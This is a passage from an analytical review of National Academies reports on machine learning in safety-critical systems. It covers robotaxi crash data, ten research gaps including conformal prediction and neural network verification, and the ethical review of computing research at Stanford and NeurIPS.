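The insurance results were nearly as good against recent cars with modern driver assistance, at 86 and 90 percent. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues extended the crash comparison to 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

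These results are strong evidence that a system with learned components can be safe enough for public roads. The New Lines Institute (2026), a Washington research organisation, argues that the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical applications has sharply limited its benefits and will continue to do so. That may be true of many industries, but driverless cars are a counterexample, since one company had passed 200 million driverless miles by February 2026.

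However, being safer than human drivers is a much easier target than one failure in a billion hours. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US traffic death rate of about 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about 400 deaths per billion hours. People evidently tolerate far more risk on the road than in the air. A robotaxi with a tenth of the human death rate would still be at about 40 times the limit that the committee presents as a common baseline.

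The mileage is also too small to support strong conclusions about deaths. Even with no deaths, a company would need about 224 million miles to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate was below 1.34 per 100 million miles. Waymo's first 200 million miles amount to roughly 10 million hours at 20 miles an hour, about 1/300 of what the billion-hour target would require.

Most of the good evidence comes from one company, Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* points out that calculating crash rates requires mileage data, which limits the main studies to operators that publish it. The involvement of Waymo's staff is a reason for some caution, although a company can't select or redefine insurance claims as easily as its own crash reports.

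*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses a wider count and estimates that US autonomous vehicles had about 9.4 incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. The rate fell, but mileage grew by a factor of about 3.3, so the total number of incidents nearly doubled. The 2025 mileage is a rough figure, extrapolated from Waymo's announcements and two different estimates of its market share.

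*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) reports only 1.67 incidents per million miles for an earlier period. This rate can't be reliably compared with the slightly higher human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes. The incident database includes near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police, and it draws on several places while the mileage covers only California. When two counts of roughly the same thing differ by a factor of three or more, different definitions probably explain much of the gap. The studies that match the type of crash and the place deserve more weight.

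These data don't separate the causes of Waymo's record. Better models, several kinds of sensor, a restricted operating area and cautious driving may all have contributed. The data do support the conclusion that, in the cities and conditions the company chose, the whole system can be much safer than its parts would suggest.

A system's design can also fail to compensate for a classifier's errors. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The National Academies committee describes how the perception system switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking. Even with the same faulty classifier, a rule to slow down for any solid object in the car's path, whatever its type, could have helped.

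The committee adds that companies have reported more than 3,000 crashes since 2021. We can infer almost nothing about risk from that number without knowing the miles driven or the severity of the crashes.

### Showing safety before use

The National Academies committee found that regulatory guidance has progressed but that safety-critical systems still need new standards, rules and testing methods. General rules for AI have to fit with each industry's existing rules, which differ even in when the regulator becomes involved. According to the committee, US aviation authorities usually become involved early in the development of an aircraft system, while the road safety regulator more often does so near the end.

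An international working group is drafting ISO/IEC TS 22440, a specification for AI in functional safety that could become the basis for standards in several industries. The committee also listed NIST's AI Safety Institute, under its old name, among the bodies making progress.

The report's boldest proposal is that manufacturers should show that a system is sufficiently safe before it goes into broad use, instead of waiting for investigators to find the problem after an accident. But the most convincing evidence of safety comes from use. No company could have driven 224 million miles on a test track, and a strict rule might have kept robotaxis off the road and left the driving to humans, who crash more often. Since the proposal applies only to broad use, it leaves room for a compromise in which a company starts with a small fleet and gets permission to expand it based on its safety record.

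The committee proposes supplementing road experience with test sites and "digital twins", detailed simulations of a vehicle and its surroundings. It also suggests something like a driving test, in which a car performs a set of tasks in different light and weather. A short test works for people because someone who can turn left on one street can generally turn left on another. The same may not be true of a model, as the drone controller that lost on a slightly altered track shows. The committee therefore wants experts to regularly change and randomise the scenarios, so that developers cannot build a car to pass a known test.

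The report's most practical proposal may be that companies report near misses as well as crashes to an independent, publicly funded body, as in aviation. Deaths are too rare to give an early warning. If near misses of a certain kind are a thousand times as common, a dangerous software change could be detected after a few hundred thousand miles instead of a few hundred million. This works only if near misses predict crashes and companies define them the same way, and the conflicting robotaxi counts suggest the definitions need attention first.

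## The 2025 report's research agenda: ten gaps

The robotaxi record suggests that good system design can make up for many weaknesses in learned components, but engineers can't learn from it how to improve those components or how to judge a new system before it carries passengers. The National Academies committee lists ten research gaps on these problems in Chapter 4 of *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*. It found that using machine learning safely in physical systems requires a new engineering discipline that draws on both machine learning and systems engineering.

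| Gap | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| 1 | Tools for specifying what data a component needs and for collecting them |
| 2 | Benchmark datasets and learning tasks for safety-critical systems |
| 3 | Learning algorithms and theory that deal with separate scenarios |
| 4 | Practical ways to prevent or detect the learning of non-causal relationships |
| 5 | Methods of explaining predictions that work on a large scale |
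| 6 | A general way to represent uncertainty about complex predictions |
| 7 | A general way to calibrate that uncertainty |
| 8 | Verification of larger networks, and new approaches to verification |
| 9 | Methods for evaluating whole applications throughout their life |
| 10 | Metrics and guardrails for particular scenarios and tasks |

### Data and benchmarks (gaps 1 to 3)

Most machine learning researchers start with a dataset somebody has already collected, whereas a safety engineer would first write down which conditions the data must cover. The committee thought the tools for specifying these conditions were inadequate. It mentions one classical tool, principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a dataset varies most. In street photographs, the direction of greatest variation might be overall brightness. The analysis would then help a team notice a shortage of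 night images, but it could easily miss a shortage of wheelchair users, who account for very little of the variation. The committee therefore wants to combine such analysis with engineers' knowledge of what can vary on the road.

Data about users are even harder to collect. Researchers can study how drivers misunderstand a car's software by having a hidden person act as the software while the drivers say what they are thinking. The researchers then have to guess what each driver knew at each moment.

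The committee found public datasets for only a few safety-critical applications. It wants new ones that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. A component would have to keep risk below a set limit across a range of mixes of these scenarios, including mixes that differ from the one in the training data.

Standard learning algorithms assume that the mix of conditions stays the same. In a made-up example, network A misses 0.1 percent of pedestrians by day and 2 percent at night, while network B misses 0.5 percent by day and 0.6 percent at night. If a tenth of pedestrians appear at night, A misses 0.29 percent overall and B misses 0.51 percent, so ordinary training favours A. If half appear at night, A misses 1.05 percent and B misses 0.55 percent.

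*Distributionally robust learning* is the existing method closest to what the committee wants. It chooses the network that does best under the worst plausible mix. Here that network is B, which misses about three-quarters more pedestrians than A under the usual mix. The committee worries about this kind of excessive caution and suggests switching between models. Using A by day and B at night would miss only 0.15 percent of pedestrians under the usual mix, but the car would have to detect which scenario it is in. That is easy for day and night but much harder for a street where children are playing out of sight.

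*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes public test sets for safety-related networks, covering aircraft collision warnings, aircraft maintenance and power grids. These sets test verification software, and a tool earns ten points for each correct answer regardless of the possible harm. They could be a starting point for gap 2, but somebody would have to add the severities.

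### Shortcuts and explanations (gaps 4 and 5)

A network that recognises bears by the snow behind them has learned a shortcut. Builders who suspect this can add training pictures of bears on grass and dogs in snow, so that snow no longer distinguishes bears from dogs, but they can't do the same for a shortcut nobody has thought of. The committee has some hope for causal methods, which try to learn only relationships that would still hold if the scene were deliberately changed. These methods often need data from controlled interventions, such as changing the background but not the animal. Such data are easy to make for pictures of bears but not for near-collisions.

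The committee says the goal in safety-critical systems is to guarantee that every learned relationship has a causal basis. This seems stricter than safety requires. A network can reasonably use a pavement as a cue for pedestrians, even though being near a pavement isn't what makes someone a pedestrian. Relying on the cue becomes dangerous where it fails, for example when a driver gets out of a broken-down car on a motorway. It may be enough to show that a correlation holds throughout the operational domain, which is difficult but testable.

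Explanations can help engineers find shortcuts. One method the committee cites estimates *Shapley values*, which divide the credit for an output among the features of the input. Suppose a network's score for "bear" is 0 with neither the snow nor the animal's shape visible, 60 with the snow alone, 20 with the shape alone and 90 with both. Adding the snow raises the score by 60 if the shape is missing and by 70 if it is present, so the snow's Shapley value is the average, 65. The value for the shape is 25. An engineer who sees these values will know that the network relies more on the snow than on the animal's shape. But 20 features have more than a million possible combinations, so practical methods have to approximate the values.

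Other methods identify the parts of an image or the training examples that influenced a decision. The committee compares all these methods to software debuggers, which are useful but take a lot of work. Someone has to judge whether each explanation makes sense, which a team can do for a few hundred images but not for every image a fleet of cars records.

Models that wrote out their reasoning might save some of this labour, but evidence from 2025 is discouraging. *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (Carchidi, 2026) describes an Arizona State University experiment with three transformers, the type of network behind large language models. The researchers trained them to plan a route through a grid, using the written steps of a path-finding algorithm. The model trained on deliberately corrupted steps performed best. Evidently, a model can reach good answers after writing steps that do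 not justify them. The task was narrow and the result may not carry over to commercial models, but engineers should check a model's written reasoning before using it in a safety case.

### Uncertainty (gaps 6 and 7)

A car can slow down when its software's predictions are uncertain, provided that the software estimates that uncertainty accurately. Engineers call a network *calibrated* if, for example, the predictions it makes with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. *Temperature scaling*, one of the methods the committee cites, divides a network's raw scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities. If "pedestrian" has a raw score of 4 and "post" a score of 0, the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 98 percent. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 88 percent.

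Engineers need little data to choose one number. In some tasks, such as predicting where a pedestrian will go, the car could even adjust that number on the road, because its sensors record the outcome within seconds. But a single number cannot correct a network that is overconfident in fog and underconfident in sunshine.

Predicting movement is harder than choosing a label. Researchers often describe a person's future position with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. If a pedestrian at a corner will turn either left or right, a single bell curve centred between the two gives the highest probability to going straight ahead, where she is least likely to go. The committee found that researchers seem to need a new representation of uncertainty for each new problem and that they calibrate the complicated ones ad hoc. It wants general methods for representing uncertainty and for calibrating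 those representations.

The chapter's most rigorous method for simple labels is *conformal prediction*, which replaces a single label with a set that has a chosen probability of containing the right one.

### Building a 99 percent prediction set

The committee took its example of conformal prediction from Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, who give the procedure in full. Suppose that a car's vision network has finished training. The team takes 1,000 labelled images that the network has never seen, which form the *calibration set*. For each image x with correct label y, it computes a score from the probability f that the network gave to the correct label:

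s = 1 − f(x, y)

If the network gave a pedestrian 95 percent, the score is 0.05. If it gave her 3 percent, the score is 0.97, so a high score means a bad mistake. The team sorts the 1,000 scores from lowest to highest and takes as its threshold the score at rank k:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here n is the number of calibration images and α is the error rate the team will accept. For a 99 percent set, α is 0.01 and k is 1,001 × 0.99 = 990.99, rounded up to 991, so the threshold is the 991st lowest score.

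Suppose this score is 0.98. The prediction set for any new image then contains every label to which the network gives a probability of at least 2 percent. On a clear image, where "pedestrian" gets 99.5 percent, the set contains only that label. On a dark image, the network might give 55 percent to "post", 30 percent to "pedestrian", 14 percent to "cyclist" and 1 percent to "bin", so the set contains the first three. A car that brakes whenever the set includes a person would brake here, even though the network's first choice was a post.

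The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the 1,001 positions before, between and after the 1,000 sorted scores. The probability that it is no higher than the 991st is 991/1,001, or just over 99 percent. In general, leaving aside ties between scores:

1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the correct label) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

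The argument doesn't depend on how good the network is, so the guarantee holds even for a terrible one. But a model that fits the data badly will produce large prediction sets, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out, and a set that includes almost every kind of object gives a car very little information.

### What the guarantee leaves out

There are only n scores, so the rank k cannot be higher than n, and (n + 1) × α must therefore be at least 1. If the team asks for an error rate below 1/(n + 1), the threshold becomes infinite and the set contains every possible label, which makes it always correct but useless. With 1,000 calibration images, the lowest error rate that can give an informative set is one in 1,001.

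For the committee's baseline of one error in a billion, the team would need 999,999,999 calibration images. At ten seconds each, labelling them would take one person about 1,400 working years. The labels would also have to be almost perfect, because the threshold would be the highest score. That score would probably come from a mislabelled image, and the sets would again include nearly everything.

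The braking system in the earlier example had an easier target of one failure in 5,000 emergencies. An informative set at that level needs only 4,999 calibration images of people in the car's path. With that many images the threshold is the highest score, so a single wrong label could still ruin it, but with about 50,000 images the team could use the tenth highest score instead. Conformal prediction is therefore practical for the kind of target a component has when other parts of the car also reduce the risk.

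The guarantee is also an average over all images. If one pedestrian in 1,000 uses a wheelchair, the sets could leave out the correct label for every wheelchair user and still be right 99 percent of the time. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee a given error rate for each input except by returning every label. As a compromise, Angelopoulos and Bates describe calibrating separately for each group. A 99 percent guarantee for wheelchair users would need at least 99 images of them. To find that many by chance, the team would have to photograph about 99,000 pedestrians.

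A team also has only one calibration set, and chance may push its coverage above or below the target. A formula in Angelopoulos and Bates implies that nominal 99 percent prediction sets calibrated on 1,000 images will usually contain the right answer between 98.3 and 99.5 percent of the time. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that this variation grows considerably when the calibration set shrinks from 1,000 examples to 100, and proposes a different way to choose the threshold that still gives a useful guarantee. This is helpful in fields such as medicine, where labelled examples can be scarce.

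The most serious limit is the assumption that new data resemble the calibration data. If the team calibrates in summer and the car drives through snow, the argument about ranks fails and the true error rate could be anything. The National Academies committee recognises that engineers must calibrate for the conditions a system meets after deployment, but its chapter on the gaps does not mention that the guarantee is only an average, which readers who set safety targets need to know.

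### Verifying a network by bounding its outputs (gap 8)

A test checks one input at a time. *Verification* tries to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a given range. A tiny made-up network shows how. Let x be a change in brightness, from −1 (much darker) to 1 (much brighter). The network has two internal neurons and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂

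The network reports a pedestrian if y is above zero, and engineers want to prove that it reports one at every brightness. A verifier starts by bounding each neuron. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5 and 1.5. The lower bound is below zero, so the proof fails.

The network is fine, but the bound is too loose because it allows both neurons to equal 1 at once, which can't happen. The verifier therefore splits the problem into two cases. h₂ is 0 when x is zero or more, and h₁ is 0 when x is zero or less. In both cases y is at least 0.5. The two cases cover every brightness, so the proof is complete.

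Splitting also makes verification computationally demanding. Each neuron that needs a split can double the number of cases, so 30 of them could produce more than a billion. Good tools discard most cases early, but the committee notes that the computation required still grows exponentially with the depth of splitting.

The committee concluded that verification is "orders of magnitude behind" current perception models. Researchers were testing the leading methods on small images, such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and even medium-sized networks for these images were difficult to verify. The committee thought that existing methods could not scale to give meaningful guarantees for foundation models, and it recommended a "trust but verify" approach for them.

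### The 2026 verification competition

The annual VNN-COMP competition is the best place to check this judgment. Its organisers run each team's software on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each problem. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The competition grew to 11 teams and 30 sets in 2026.

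The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, includes the method the committee had named as the state of the art. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent, by proving the property or finding an input that violates it. This percentage varied widely between kinds of network.

| Problem set | Parameters | Proved | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
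| Power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Large photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Verification now works well for small controllers. The collision-warning networks have only five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, so one proof can cover a whole range of encounters. When researchers first ran these checks, some took days and some never finished. The winning tool now settles each in under two minutes, and it also found 47 violations.

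The committee cites VGGNet16 as an example of a network large enough to cause difficulty, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its problems. However, some of those problems alter only one pixel, and the network's design dates from 2014. The vision transformers are about 1,800 times smaller, but the tool left 77 of their 200 problems undecided. The number of parameters is evidently a poor guide to difficulty, although the comparison is not quite fair because the transformer set leaves out easy images. These transformers have only two or three layers and are too inaccurate to use in a car, classifying about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

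Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but this claim needs checking. Hardly any of the problems have a known violation, so false proofs may go undetected, and the organisers penalised ACT for ten answers on other sets.

Wrong answers are a wider concern, since verifiers are also software. The organisers penalised α,β-CROWN once and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, 94 times. The organisers eventually want to require tools to supply proofs of the properties they claim to have verified. This would be valuable in a safety case, because an engineer would no longer have to trust the tool. Such proofs may be needed more as AI writes more verifiers. Developers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, and it incurred no penalties.

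Most of the image proofs also cover only one photograph and tiny changes to its pixels, which in the transformer set are at most 1/255 of the brightness scale. They don't cover the same scene in snow or a photograph of a new street. Even so, many networks fail verification. Ladner and colleagues report on networks trained specially to be easy to verify. The best classified 84 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly but had a proof of robustness for only 66 percent.

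The National Academies committee suggests a better approach: training a generative model to produce realistic variations, such as bad weather, and then verifying the classifier over everything that model can produce. It calls a paper by Wu and colleagues promising, without mentioning in the chapter that the committee's chair, George Pappas, was a co-author. In 2026, six tools solved all 72 problems in a set built this way. The images were slanted handwritten digits, so the result shows only that the idea works on a very small scale. For road images, a proof would be only as reliable as the generator's simulation of conditions such as snow.

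The committee's judgment is therefore still right for perception, but too gloomy for small controllers with few inputs.

### Evaluating a model and evaluating an application (gaps 9 and 10)

The committee distinguishes *learner-centric* evaluation, which measures the quality of a model, from *application-centric* evaluation, which measures how the complete system behaves where people use it. The two can rank a pair of models in opposite order. Suppose one pedestrian detector fails on a random 3 percent of video frames, while another fails on only 1 percent, but these include every frame that shows a few particular people. The second detector scores better when tested on separate images. In a car, though, the first will nearly always detect a missed person in the next frame, while the second may never detect some people.

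Speed is another difference. If a more accurate network takes 0.4 seconds longer to respond, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers another 5.6 metres before it starts to brake. The committee therefore wants models to be tested for computing performance, security and other qualities as well as accuracy. Its example is HELM, a project that scores language models on seven qualities, including accuracy, robustness and running time, and examines the trade-offs between them. The committee stresses that language models are not yet ready for safety-critical use.

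Even a broad test of this kind tests only the model. The committee found little published guidance on evaluating systems once they are installed or in daily use, when a small change to the data, settings or surroundings can have large effects. Researchers have concentrated on the reliability of models, begun to study their robustness and largely ignored resilience. The committee calls application-centric evaluation "largely a green field", which is a little too strong because the robotaxi crash and insurance studies evaluate an application in use. But those studies required millions of miles on public roads, and developers need methods they can use earlier.

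The last gap concerns what to measure. The committee argues that if a system cannot recognise when it has left its operational domain, meaningful safety metrics for the model alone are nearly impossible. This is hard to reconcile with gap 2, which calls for benchmarks that score a component by its risk. The committee may mean that such benchmarks are useful for comparing components, while approval should depend on measures of the whole system, such as how close a car comes to pedestrians in a given scenario.

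### Priorities, cost and uptake

The National Academies advertise that the report "presents research priorities", but the chapter on the gaps doesn't rank them, estimate their cost, set dates or give criteria for judging when a gap has closed. The 2022 report on teaming didn't rank its objectives either, but it did sort them into three periods. Verification is the only gap with an existing measure of progress, the annual competition.

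The committee could have used its own argument to put the gaps in a rough order. Scenario-based algorithms need scenario-based benchmarks, and researchers must choose a representation of uncertainty before they can calibrate it. Application-centric evaluation should arguably come first, because without it researchers cannot tell whether progress on the other gaps improves safety.

Surprisingly, none of the ten gaps is specifically about detecting unfamiliar objects. The committee calls collecting data for this task a key challenge for systems in open worlds, asks for benchmarks, and ends the chapter with several open questions about it, including how to estimate how many kinds of object are missing from the training data. Detecting unfamiliar objects seems at least as urgent as better explanations, since a car has to react to a strange object before anyone can explain the prediction.

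The report has had some influence on policy writing. Carchidi, in his paper for the New Lines Institute, relies on it for the claim that statistical learning alone cannot meet safety standards. He also repeats the committee's figure of 99.99999999 percent, which has one nine too many. The committee did not propose a budget, but Carchidi does. He wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of investment over five years, starting with $200 million in the first year, and the National Science Foundation to spend another $80 million to $100 million on a research institute. He also wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST to convene experts on new evaluation metrics, which would help with gaps 9 and 10.

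Most of the money would go to *neuro-symbolic AI*, which combines learned networks with explicit rules and logic. Carchidi proposes this remedy. The committee does not, although its call in gap 8 for approaches "beyond scaling" leaves room for it. His evidence includes tests on a block-stacking puzzle. OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8 percent of the standard problems but only 23.6 percent of those needing at least 20 steps, while a traditional rule-based planner solved them all. The model dates from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to current models. The puzzle also suits a planner because its rules are completely known, whereas a car's main difficulty is recognising what is in front of it, and rules can't help much until it has done so.

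Carchidi answers that neuro-symbolic research is a hedge and needn't take much money away from machine learning. That is a fair argument for funding some of it, but a weaker one for giving it $1.5 billion, because several of the committee's ten gaps, such as data collection and application-centric evaluation, would remain whichever kind of AI succeeds.

Other researchers were drawing up a similar agenda before the National Academies published theirs. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) came out of a February 2025 workshop at the University of Pennsylvania for researchers funded by the National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning-enabled systems and others who study AI safety. It covers chatbots and medical advice as well as robots, and notes that safety is less well defined for the first two because its meaning depends on context.

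## The 2022 report on responsible computing research and ethical review

The National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022) is about the stage when researchers choose what to study and may not know what products will follow. The 2023 and 2025 studies are about a later stage, judging systems that somebody is building or wants to use. The 2022 report covers research on computing itself, not the norms for using AI to do science in other fields.

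The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major federal funder of academic computing research, requested and paid for the study. Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard University, chaired the 14-member committee. Most members worked at universities, but one was at Microsoft Research and two held positions at Google or its parent company, Alphabet.

NSF wanted to know how funders, research institutions and individual researchers could plan, carry out and evaluate computing research responsibly. Fondazione Bassetti (2022), an Italian foundation that promotes responsible innovation, published an edited version of the statement of task, which also included the harder questions of which systems of governance or regulation would be feasible and what evidence existed that they led to ethically desirable results. The National Academies committee could say little about either. It decided early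 that few if any such systems existed, and it found hardly any data on how well its own recommendations would work. It also set aside national security and, in keeping with its task, made no direct recommendations on regulating technology.

### How harm can begin before there is a product

The National Academies committee's clearest example is facial recognition, which grew out of research on recognising objects in images. Neural networks learned to recognise objects from pictures in which people had boxed and labelled them. With enough labelled pictures, the same method worked for faces.

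Detecting faces was technically much like detecting other objects, but people have an interest in who photographs them. Researchers bought collections of faces, accepted donated ones, or quietly copied pictures from newspaper websites and photo-sharing sites such as Flickr. The people in those pictures had lost some control over how their faces were used before any police force bought a product.

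The committee also argues that no research is free of value judgments. A team that designs faster chips prioritizes computing power, while a team that looks for less polluting materials prioritizes the environment. The committee compares this to a restaurant menu, which has to list the dishes in some order, and any order slightly influences what diners choose. The argument is convincing, but many such choices have trivial effects, and the comparison doesn't help researchers tell which ones matter.

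The practical reason to act early is that mistakes are easier to correct. A team still writing its proposal can easily choose a different source of photographs, but once it has published the collection, it can't retrieve the copies other people have downloaded.

### The ethical and social ideas

The National Academies committee separates *intrinsic values*, which matter in themselves, from *instrumental values*, which matter because they help people realise the intrinsic ones. It lists six intrinsic values: autonomy, well-being, equality, justice and the legitimate use of power, the self-determination of groups, and a thriving natural environment. Privacy, fairness, safety, transparency and assurance are instrumental.

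The distinction can make a vague dispute more specific. During the COVID-19 pandemic, phones could record which other phones had been nearby to help health authorities trace infections. People who argue about "privacy against public health" may make no progress, but if they ask what privacy protects in this case, they may find that the main worry is a government using the records to identify its opponents' friends. Deleting the records after two weeks would reduce that worry with little harm to public health. The committee offers no method for weighing the values that still conflict, and it says that no checklist could replace researchers' own thinking.

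The committee takes from social science the idea that computing systems are sociotechnical, meaning that their effects depend on the people, organisations and laws around them as well as on their code. NIST's framework also takes this view. For example, a court may use a program to predict which defendants will commit another crime if released before trial. Statisticians can check the program's error rate over many cases, but if a judge keeps one defendant in jail because of its prediction, nobody can find out whether that person would have been a danger. A more accurate program would make fewer mistakes, but the defendant would still need a way to challenge the decision.

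### What review boards leave out

US universities already have *institutional review boards*, which must approve research on people before it starts. Their guiding principles come from the Belmont Report of 1979, a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, in which doctors left Black men with the disease untreated. The Common Rule, a set of federal regulations, turned these principles into procedures.

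Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe two limits of institutional review boards. The boards have authority only over research on human subjects, and many decline to review projects that study an algorithm. Even when a project involves people, under federal rules a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

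Suppose a laboratory builds a program that recognises people by the way they walk, and tests it on 20 volunteers. The ethics review board checks that the volunteers consented and that their recordings are secure. It is not supposed to ask whether a government might use the program to identify protesters. If the laboratory uses public videos instead, the board might not review the project at all. Reviews often miss environmental damage too, because many universities' ethics policies barely cover the energy that large computations use.

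A good argument for this limit is that a board that could stop a study because of what others might do with the results would have great power over what scientists may learn. The National Academies committee wanted a separate process to complement the boards and did not propose giving them that power.

### What the committee asked of each group

The committee made eight recommendations, most of them in several parts. The same advice often applies to more than one group.

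| Who has to act | What the committee wanted |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Work with ethicists and social scientists from the start, involve the people affected, and document the limits of code, data and models |
| Universities | Teach ethics within computing courses, give researchers access to expert advice, and count work on social effects towards promotion |
| Conferences and journals | Judge how well papers deal with ethical issues, publish the criteria, and adopt procedures for withdrawing papers |
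| Funders | Require ethical considerations in proposals and project reports, put qualified people on review panels, and pay for outside experts |
| Companies | Follow the same practices in their own laboratories, reward them in performance reviews, and share data with academics |
| Government | Make policies and regulations against harmful effects, with researchers' advice (a conclusion, not a recommendation) |

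Funders and publishers have the most leverage because researchers need grants and publications. The National Academies committee wanted funders to ask about ethics in the main body of a proposal rather than in a separate section that researchers might treat as an add-on. It also wanted project reports to describe any problems that came up later. It recognised that young researchers might hide a problem for fear of losing their next grant, so it wanted funders to respond with guidance instead of penalties.

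The report also called on scientific societies to set criteria for releasing code, data or models that might do harm. A team could release a model to everyone, restrict its licence, monitor its users, or publish a weakened version that still lets others check the results.

The committee's demands on companies are weaker. It accepted that each company's managers and shareholders must decide what research to do and how. That is realistic, but it gives the organisations that turn research into products the most freedom to ignore the advice.

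Fondazione Bassetti thought the report interpreted responsibility very narrowly because it dealt with research practices and not the aims of research. This is only partly fair, since the committee did ask funders to invest in work on goals such as sustainability and disaster planning, and to look to outside advisers for priorities. The criticism is stronger on public involvement, because the committee said more about consulting and informing people than about letting them share in decisions.

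### Stanford's review before the money arrives

The National Academies committee pointed funders to two working examples of early review, at Stanford University and Microsoft Research. Both institutions had a member on the committee. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review has published the more useful evidence. It works with an AI institute at the university that awards research grants, in five steps:

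1. Researchers submit a statement with their grant application, usually of about a page. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain what they will do about them in the design of the project.
2. The institute judges the applications on their scientific merit and passes on those it would like to fund.
3. At least two members of a panel of academics read each proposal. They score their level of concern from 1 to 5, which the applicants do not see, and write comments, which the applicants do see.
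4. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals and asks some teams to respond, sometimes more than once.
5. The panel sends its recommendation to the institute, which makes the final decision and releases the money.

In a project on AI tutors, for example, the panel noticed that a program rewarded for keeping students enrolled might concentrate on the students who were easiest to keep and neglect those from poorer families, who drop out more often. The researchers agreed to work with experts on educational equity throughout the project.

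Bernstein and colleagues report that in the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked the applicants for all six large grants and ten of the small ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported all 41 proposals.

People from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey afterwards. All of them were willing to go through the review again, and 58 percent said it had influenced the design of their project. That included four of the six people whom the panel had asked to respond (67 percent) and, as the published chart implies, 11 of the other 20 (55 percent). If one of those four had answered differently, the share would have been lower among the six than among the others.

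The effect appeared smaller in the interviews, where four of 16 grant holders could name a specific change they had made. One of these had reorganised the whole project around privacy. Six others were too early in their projects to name a change but expected the review to have an effect. Another said that the panel's comments came too late because the team had already collected its data, which supports the case for reviewing projects early.

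The trial had no comparison group and no record of what researchers thought beforehand. Some researchers had applied partly because of the ethics review. The people who designed the review also wrote the evaluation, although outsiders did the interviews. The results show that researchers will tolerate such a review and that it changes some projects, but they can't show that the changes prevented any harm.

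### NeurIPS and review at publication

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, raises ethical questions at the end of a project. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) describes how the conference took the novel step in 2020 of requiring every paper to include a broader impact statement that considered possible harms as well as benefits. Technical reviewers checked whether the statement was adequate and could flag a paper for ethical concerns. Flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a group of ethics advisers.

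The advisers received 13 papers, a tiny fraction of submissions. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the statement or remove problematic data.

NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist the next year. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022) reports that the conference still encouraged authors to write a statement, now focused on negative effects, and could reject papers on ethical grounds. Bengio, Raji and colleagues write in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (2021) that the organisers also set out to expand the ethics review. The conference therefore asked less of every author and examined doubtful papers more closely. This is a sensible use of reviewers' time, but it partly abandons the original aim of making every researcher think about consequences.

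| | Review board | Stanford review | NeurIPS in 2020 | NeurIPS in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | People taking part in the research | Society, groups within it and the world | Benefits and harms of the work | Mainly harms |
| When it happens | Before data collection | Before funding | At publication | At publication |
| What researchers provide | Detailed research plan | Statement and replies to the panel | Required statement | Checklist, with a statement encouraged |
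| What it can withhold | Permission to start | A recommendation to fund | Publication | Publication |

If such reviews had existed when researchers were first collecting photographs of faces, Stanford's reviewers could have questioned where the photographs came from before anyone copied them, while NeurIPS reviewers could have acted only afterward. But Stanford's review covers one institute's grants, while a conference can reach authors in many countries, including those at companies that never apply for a grant. The National Academies committee reasonably recommended review at both the grant and conference stages.

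The report advises against separate ethics sections, but Stanford uses a separate statement, as NeurIPS did. The advice may still be right, although a panel can find and compare separate statements more easily. Nobody has tested which format makes researchers think harder about ethics.

### Whether researchers can foresee how others will use their work

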